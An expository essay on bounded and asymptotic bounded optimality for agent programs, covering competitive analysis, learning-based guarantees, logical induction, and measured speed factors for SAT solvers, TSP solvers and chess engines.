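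Another defence starts from the observation that performance can't depend strongly on speed everywhere. Roughgarden explains it with caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used pages of data. When a program needs a page that isn't in the cache, the computer has to fetch it from slow memory, which is called a *page fault*. To make room, the usual rule evicts the page that has gone unused for longest. For a cache of c pages, every deterministic rule has a competitive ratio of at least c, which absurdly suggests that online rules compare worse with the ideal as caches grow. With a cache of 2c pages, however, the usual rule has at most about twice as many faults as an ideal rule with c pages.

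If halving the usual rule's cache from 2c to c pages at most doubles its faults, then with c pages it has at most about four times as many faults as the ideal rule with the same cache. Halving the cache can more than double the faults, but not at many sizes, because the fault rate soon becomes low in absolute terms as the cache grows. Seven doublings of the cache that each more than halve the faults bring the rate from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent.

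The same argument also limits how much an ABO program can lose. A program that is ABO at every speed with factor k loses at most V_opt(M) − V_opt(M/k) on machine M. If values lie between 0 and 1, these maximum losses on M, kM, k²M and so on add up to at most 1. For example, if k = 4 and each of ten machines is four times as fast as the one before, the program can lose more than 0.25 on at most three of them. But a designer can't tell from this argument whether M is one of those machines.

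Phillips and colleagues also speculate that if a little extra speed makes an algorithm good on every input, the inputs on which it does badly at normal speed may have a special structure that is rare in practice. They suggest judging the method by the algorithms it leads people to choose and by whether it helps distinguish usefully between them.

A little information about job lengths can replace the extra speed, so that both schedulers run on equally fast machines. Gupta and colleagues assume that the scheduler learns a job's length when a fraction ε of it remains. Until then, a job that has run for e minutes must be at least e/(1 − ε) minutes long. Their algorithm treats this minimum as the job's length and runs SRPT. With ε = 0.5, for example, a job of unknown length that has run for 3 minutes counts as a 6-minute job. The competitive ratio is 1/ε rounded up, which is the lowest possible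 for a deterministic algorithm. It is 2 if the scheduler learns each job's length halfway through and 10 if it learns it with a tenth of the job remaining.

A scheduler with no information about job lengths can do at least as well as the informed scheduler if its machine is 1/(1 − ε) times as fast. It can finish each job when the informed scheduler would receive that job's length, then idle while the informed scheduler completes it. For ε = 0.1, the speed is about 1.11 and the ratio is at most 10, the same as in Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs's bound.

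### Accepting a loss in value

A designer who wants a direct guarantee on M can ask for a program whose value is within a fixed ratio or a fixed amount of the best. Russell and Subramanian prove a fixed-amount guarantee (Theorem 7) for agents that learn their decision rules from experience.

For each running time up to some maximum, a learning algorithm studies a set of training episodes and returns one rule, together with an estimate of the rule's quality. The designer makes no assumption about what the correct rule looks like, only that the candidates come from a finite language. With probability at least 1 − δ, each learned rule is within ε of the best one in the language with that running time. With probability at least 1 − δ_q, each estimate is within ε_q of the rule's true quality. The designer then builds the sequence of rules that looks best according to the estimates. If l is the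 resulting program, the theorem says that

V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q,

where l_opt is the best program made of rules from the language.

The proof replaces each rule in l_opt with the learned rule that has the same running time. This lowers the sequence's value by at most ε, because the value is a weighted average of the rules' qualities. The estimated value of the resulting sequence may be up to ε_q too low, and that of the sequence the designer chooses instead may be up to ε_q too high. The total loss is therefore at most ε + 2ε_q, which is 0.04 if ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01.

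Russell and Subramanian state that this holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in l_opt. That seems too optimistic, because the designer chooses among all the learned rules, and a bad estimate of any of them can mislead the choice. If there are 40 learned rules, the bound should count δ_q 40 times rather than m times. With m = 3 and δ and δ_q both equal to 0.01, the safe bound on the chance of failure is then 0.43 instead of 0.06. A modest number of extra episodes is enough to repair this, since under standard bounds it shrinks δ_q tenfold.

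A program can have a small loss in value without having a small speed factor, and vice versa. In the earlier case with a 10-second deadline, the best procedure finishes on M just in time, a clumsy version takes 11 seconds, and either earns 1 if it is on time. A third program, a quick rule, takes 1 second and earns 0.99.

| Program | Value on M | Loss on M | Best value divided by its own | Smallest k for ABO |
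|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy version | 0 | 1 | no limit | 1.1 |
| Quick rule | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 1.01 | none |
| Quick rule, then clumsy version | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 1.01 | 1.2 |

The quick rule, unlike the clumsy version, is nearly perfect on M, but it is not ABO because a faster machine cannot raise its value from 0.99 to 1. A designer who runs both in turn gets a program that is good by both standards, with a slightly higher k.

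Changing the scale of utility also affects the measures differently. If two programs earn 0.01 and 0.02, their ratio is 2. Adding 1 to every utility changes no decision, but the ratio falls to about 1.01. That change doesn't affect an additive loss, but changing the units does, so a loss of 0.04 becomes 4 if the designer scores out of 100 instead of 1. Neither change affects ABO, because it depends only on which of two values is higher. This is an advantage when the numbers are arbitrary, but when they are amounts of money, ABO doesn't distinguish a shortfall of a penny from a shortfall of a million.

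### Good behaviour in the long run

Some standards set no limit on an agent's loss at any given step and require only that the loss, or its average, tend to zero over time. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, with later rewards counting for less. The loss at each step is the gap between the value of the agent's future rewards and the most that any policy could earn from there. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if this gap tends to zero in every environment in the class, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over the first n steps tends to zero in each of them as n grows.

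Asymptotic optimality takes its limit over time, so an asymptotically optimal program may be useless for its first 10⁵⁰ steps. Worst-case ABO takes its limit over the size of the environment, and V covers everything the program does from its first action. An ABO program need not learn anything.

Even so, Lattimore and Hutter find that no agent can meet the strong standard if the class contains every deterministic environment that a program could simulate and the discounting of later rewards is computable. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing the second button many times in a row. Now suppose a different environment gives this agent the same rewards, but a long enough run of presses on the second button would unlock a reward of 1 at every later press. The agent never makes that run, so its value stays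 at least 0.25 below the best possible.

Weakly optimal agents can keep exploring, provided they do so less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter construct one for geometric discounting, in which each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. At step t, the agent has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. In its first million steps, it would start about 14 bursts and spend roughly 100 steps on them. Between bursts, it acts as if the true environment were the first one on a fixed list to fit its experience.

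No program can carry this out, because finding that first environment is not computable. No other deterministic program can be weakly optimal in this class either. For any such program, one can build an environment that simulates it, predicts its next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The program always gets 0, while a policy that always chose a different action from the program's would get 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter reply that this environment is about as complex as the agent and that the world is not usually adversarial, though an environment containing other learning agents might be. For smaller classes, such as certain environments with finitely many states, their method becomes computable if the agent has a source of random numbers.

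Their definitions also treat an agent as optimal after it blunders into an inescapable "hell" state, because no policy could do better from there. ABO penalizes the blunder because it lowers the value of the whole history. Lattimore and Hutter concede that "in practise we usually care about more immediate behaviour" and expect a formal standard for it to be hard to find.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, takes a similar approach to reasoning. It is a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities act as prices in a market that opens every day, where a contract on a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true. Each trader is a program whose running time grows as a polynomial in the number of the day. The prices meet the standard if no trader can make an unlimited profit while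 risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the statements in an easily recognised series are all provable, but the proofs are long. If their prices stayed at 0.5, a trader could keep buying contracts and make unlimited profit. The prices must therefore approach 1 along the series, even if the proofs arrive much later. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the standard, though it needs a huge amount of computing.

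The standard sets no deadline for prices to adjust. A trader may make a billion before they do, as long as its profits eventually stop growing. No program can compute a general deadline either, at least for arithmetic. The price of every provable statement tends to 1 and that of every refutable statement to 0. If a program could compute, for each statement, a day by which its price would be close to its limit, another program could use the price on that day to tell provable statements from refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, assuming arithmetic is consistent.

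Researchers disagree about whether such results help us understand agents with limited computing power. One critic groups logical induction with other theories that study the limit of perfect rationality, and argues that if the ideal is incoherent, starting there and adding limits afterwards will achieve little. For example, the critic says that if AIXI, Hutter's incomputable ideal agent, isn't worth studying, then AIXItl, a version with bounds on running time and program length, probably isn't either.

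Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, replies that logical induction is about making rationality more bounded. It addresses a problem that arises only for reasoners who can't work out all the consequences of what they know, and it treats rationality as a matter of how a reasoner improves. Demski agrees that AIXItl is the wrong way to make an ideal practical, and that research on agents may have overemphasised perfect rationality. But he considers the classical starting point useful, since probability theory began with idealised gambling games and statisticians now use it every day. He accepts that logical induction still needs massive computing power, and he attributes this to starting from the ideal and working downwards.

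Demski's defence is convincing about what the theory studies, because the traders have limited time and the standard describes what a reasoner can achieve before proofs are available. The standard is less helpful to a designer choosing a program for machine M, because it specifies neither M nor a date. An ABO claim can also be uninformative if nobody knows k and n0, but a proof usually gives their values, as the mergesort proof did with k = 128 and n0 = 1.

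## Measuring the speed factor and using it in design

Mergesort's speed factor of 128 comes from a proof that covers every possible comparison sort. Nobody has such a proof for most agent programs, but a designer can still measure a program against the best existing alternative.

Let l be the designer's program and r the best known rival. At each of several sizes n, the designer looks for the smallest k with which

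V(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V(r, M, n, E).

Let k(n) be the speed factor for inputs of size n. If value depends only on how soon a correct answer arrives, the designer can find k(n) by timing both programs on the same machine and taking the ratio of their running times. In the earlier sorting example, k(n) for insertion sort relative to mergesort is n / (32 log₂ n), which is 1 for 256 items, 3.2 for 1,024 and about 37 for 16,384.

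If a program controls when it stops, timing alone is not enough to measure the speed factor. The designer has to run the program on a faster machine, or leave it on M and slow the rival down. Slowing the rival is usually easier, but it measures the factor at the speed M/k instead of M.

If k(n) stays flat as n grows, tighter code or a faster processor can close the remaining gap at every size. If k(n) keeps growing, any given speedup is enough only up to some size, and the designer needs a different algorithm. The designer has to look at the trend, because insertion sort measured only at 256 items would look as good as the program it is compared with.

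A measured factor is only a lower limit on the k in the definition of ABO, because there may be a better rival that nobody has written. The trend may also change beyond the largest size tested.

### Satisfiability solvers

Researchers have measured such trends for programs that solve the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with three entries each, and at least one entry in every clause must be true. Random formulas with about 4.27 clauses per variable are a standard hard test, since roughly half of them are satisfiable.

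Mu and Hoos (2015), in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, measured how solvers' running times on random 3-SAT formulas grow with the number of variables. They fitted curves to the times on smaller formulas and checked the predictions on larger ones. To see how far chance could have shifted a curve, they repeatedly drew new samples from their measurements and refitted the curve.

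For a solver called kcnfs, an exponential curve and a polynomial one both fitted the running times well on formulas of 200 to 400 variables. At 550 variables, the polynomial curve predicted a median time between 972 and 1,402 seconds, and the exponential curve between 2,622 and 4,902. The measured median was 3,896 seconds, within the exponential curve's range, so a designer who had stopped at 400 variables could easily have picked the wrong curve.

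Mu and Hoos also found that two versions of another solver, march, scale significantly better than kcnfs. Dividing the measured kcnfs medians by the curve they fitted to one version, march_hi, gives the speed factor kcnfs needs to match it.

| Variables | kcnfs, measured | march_hi, fitted curve | Speed factor for kcnfs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.040 s | 0.038 s | 1.1 |
| 300 | 0.95 s | 0.87 s | 1.1 |
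| 400 | 27.6 s | 19.9 s | 1.4 |
| 500 | 751 s | 456 s | 1.6 |
| 550 | 3,896 s | 2,182 s | 1.8 |

The factor grows with formula size, so if the trend continues, no constant speedup lets kcnfs match march_hi at every size. But the growth is slow. Mu and Hoos give two slightly different fits for kcnfs, and at 1,000 variables the factor would be about 3 under one and about 5.5 under the other. At that size, march_hi would need about 90 years to solve a typical formula. On any formula that either solver can finish in a reasonable time, running kcnfs on a slightly newer computer would make up the difference.

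The factor grows much faster against solvers that use local search. The solvers kcnfs and march_hi are *complete*, meaning they search systematically and can prove that a formula has no solution. A local search solver such as WalkSAT starts with a value for every variable and changes one at a time until the formula is true. Its median times fitted a polynomial curve of roughly n^3.2, and it took 0.385 seconds at 1,000 variables. On satisfiable formulas, the fitted curves imply that a complete solver needs a speedup of about 2 to match WalkSAT at 200 variables, 100 at 400 and 3,700 at 550.

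However, WalkSAT can never report that a formula has no solution. If the designer's class includes unsatisfiable formulas and only correct answers have value, WalkSAT has value 0 on those formulas at any speed. Its lowest value at each size is then 0, so the complete solvers beat it under the worst-case definition.

These are also measurements of typical formulas. Mu and Hoos checked the slowest quarter and the slowest tenth of the local search runs, and both still fitted a polynomial. But they note that researchers generally believe SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. A sample of random formulas may contain none of the worst ones, so it can't establish a worst-case ABO claim.

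A trend may also fail to hold for a similar class of problems. Mu (2015), in *Analysing the Empirical Time Complexity of High-performance Algorithms for SAT and TSP*, repeated the analysis for 4-SAT, where each clause has four entries. On the hard random formulas, the local search solvers' running times grow exponentially or like b^√n for some constant b, instead of polynomially as before.

### Testing whether a factor is flat

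Mu's thesis work also includes a direct test for a constant factor, using the travelling salesman problem with n cities placed at random. The solver Concorde finds a shortest tour and proves that no shorter one exists, and its running times grow like a · b^√n. Mu kept the b fitted to Concorde's full running time and adjusted only a to fit the time at which Concorde first found the best tour. The fit was very good, with an a of 0.11 for finding the tour and 0.21 for finding it and proving it shortest. A program that must also prove the tour shortest therefore takes about 1.9 times as long at every size measured.

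Two other programs, LKH and EAX, look for short tours without proving that they are the shortest. The curve did not fit their times when b was held at Concorde's value, because they scale significantly better than Concorde. Mu puts b at about 1.14 for EAX and between 1.228 and 1.276 for Concorde's time to find the best tour. The speedup that Concorde needs to match EAX therefore grows by a factor of between 20 and 100 as the number of cities rises from 500 to 4,000.

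A designer can sometimes fix a growing factor by changing a setting instead of replacing the algorithm. EAX keeps a population of tours and combines them into new ones. When Mu made the population size proportional to the number of cities, a polynomial curve fitted the running times best. Changing this one setting changed the kind of growth, which faster hardware could not have done. Before giving up on an algorithm, a designer should check whether any setting needs to depend on n.

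### Chess programs on slowed machines

A chessboard has a fixed size, so a designer can't test a program across a series of sizes. The designer can instead vary the machine's speed and check whether one value of k is enough at every speed.

Elo ratings predict the results of games between chess players or programs. A player rated 400 points above another should score about 91 per cent. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) rated the chess program Stockfish 8 at different speeds. Hippke simulated slower machines by limiting how many positions the program could examine, and ran 10,000 matches against slowed copies of itself and against older programs.

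Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 on 2019 hardware. On a machine about 1,500 times slower, its rating fell to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A desktop computer from 1994 was that slow, but IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

Hippke concludes that older programs needed up to 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as Stockfish 8 to play equally well. The factor was smaller on the slowest machines, from the 386 era, where no program could examine many positions.

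The experiment shows that comparing a program with its best known rival can greatly understate the speed factor. A programmer in the mid-1990s who measured a leading chess program against its competitors would have found a factor near 1, even though a program that needed perhaps a hundredth of the computing was possible on similar machines. Hippke's figures may exaggerate this gap somewhat, because the memory stayed the same at every speed and a real computer of 1994 had much less. But Stockfish 8 is not the best possible program, since by August 2020 Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger at full speed.

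Hippke's test covers only one direction. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one:

- On the old program's hardware, how little computing does the new program need to win?
- On the new program's hardware, how much computing does the old program need to win?

With Christiano's illustrative answers of 1 per cent and 10,000 times, the old program would need a speed factor of 100 at the slow speed and 10,000 at the fast one. The factors would differ because programmers design for the machines they have, and an old program may gain little from a million extra positions. A designer who expects to change hardware should run both matches, because a factor measured on today's machine may be too small for the next one.

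To avoid distorting the result, the proposal also calls for giving the programs equal memory and excluding opening books and tables of solved endgames that took more computing to produce than the old program's developers could have obtained. It adds a third program as a check, because matches between copies of one program may overstate how much extra speed helps. It also warns that giving the old program enough computing to win may cost too much. Existing data can seldom replace these matches. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports that a well-known rating list contained no old program running on a modern machine.

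The factor can also shrink as machines get faster. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with half as much computing. On fast machines, neural-network programs can beat classical ones like Stockfish 8, so a designer who tested only on slow hardware would discard the program that could be stronger on faster hardware.

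The same difference in rating can correspond to very different speed factors. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke estimates that doubling the computing power adds about 300 points when a program has very little, but only about 30 after ten doublings. To catch up, a program that is 100 points behind therefore needs a machine about 1.3 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second.

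Fichte, Hecher and Szeider made a similar comparison for SAT in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. The modern solvers on old computers did at least as well overall, so better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

### Using the best program available

In *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (2006), Sanmay Das thinks designers should settle for the best known program. He agrees with Russell's article *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997), which argues for bounded optimality over the alternatives, but adds that making the program rational instead of each decision only moves the burden to the designer.

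For agents that have to learn, this is usually too hard to prove. Das gives the example of Mary, who must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and scores 1 for each correct one. She learns the right answer after each prediction. Full Bayesian updating would take too much computing, and none of the many practical learning methods is clearly best across all domains. Das says that even if somebody specified Mary's computing resources exactly, there would be no definite answer about which method is best for her.

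One simple learning problem does have an exact solution. In it, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler can use each machine's past payouts to compute a number called the Gittins index, then play the machine with the highest index. This strategy is optimal only if the payout probabilities never change and future winnings lose value at a constant rate. Das reports that researchers greeted even this result as almost miraculous.

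Das therefore recommends that, instead of relying on proof, designers build the best program so far developed for the problem, within the limits of the machine, and test it on problems as realistic as possible. For a program that manages somebody's finances, the test is whether we would be happy to let it manage our own.

Das objects to proofs of strict bounded optimality. ABO is easier to satisfy, but a proof still has to cover every rival program, which is just as hard for a learning agent like Mary. Measuring k(n) against the best known program fits Das's advice and gives the designer information that a ranking doesn't. If two programs are equally far behind that program, but only one has a flat speed factor, that one is the better candidate for further engineering.

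Mary's case also shows when no speed factor exists. She sees only 100 examples, and if her method draws poor conclusions from them, a faster machine only lets her draw them sooner. As the designer increases k, her score would stop rising before it reached the rival's. Further engineering of the same method can't fix this.

Das points out that when an agent's tasks share one machine, the best overall design may not be the best for any single task. Suppose an agent divides its processor equally among four tasks, and the designer compares it on each task with a specialist that has the whole machine. Even if the agent's methods are as good as the specialists', it will seem to need a machine four times as fast on every task. The designer should instead measure the speed factor on the whole workload, comparing the agent with others that also have to do all four tasks.

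### What became of the 1995 proposals

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable, that designers can provably achieve it, and that one can usefully define artificial intelligence as the study of it. They were least sure of the definition, which they said "may, or may not, stand the test of time." They acknowledged that their proofs covered only very simple agents. Research on contract schedules continued into the 2020s, but much of what else they proposed remained a plan in the article.

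One of their proposals would have been especially useful for measurement. They suggested a "utility-based analogue to 'big-O' notation" that could describe the performance of any agent design, including suboptimal ones. ABO gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish a program that falls behind slowly from one that falls behind fast. The article doesn't define the notation, but one way to do it is to let the speed factor depend on n. A program l would have speed factor g(n) if, for some n0, every rival l′ and every n > n0,

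V*(l, g(n)M, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E).

ABO is then the case in which g is constant. Among comparison sorts, if value falls as time passes, mergesort has g(n) = 128 and insertion sort has g(n) = 4n / log₂ n, or about 410 for 1,024 items. The measured factors for kcnfs and Concorde are estimates of such functions, but only against particular rivals and for typical problems. The notation would have the same problem with fixed deadlines as ABO, because a program that does nothing could still have g(n) = 1.

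Russell and Subramanian also wanted to extend the theory to agents that learn while they act, not only beforehand. They expected that an agent whose program is too small for its environment would have no stable best configuration. It would have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as its program became obsolete.

For such an agent, a speed factor measured today may not apply to next month's version. The designer would have to compare whole histories, starting from the first action and including what the agent loses while learning. Das says researchers who study learning agents should do the same, but have mostly asked whether an algorithm eventually finds the best way to act.
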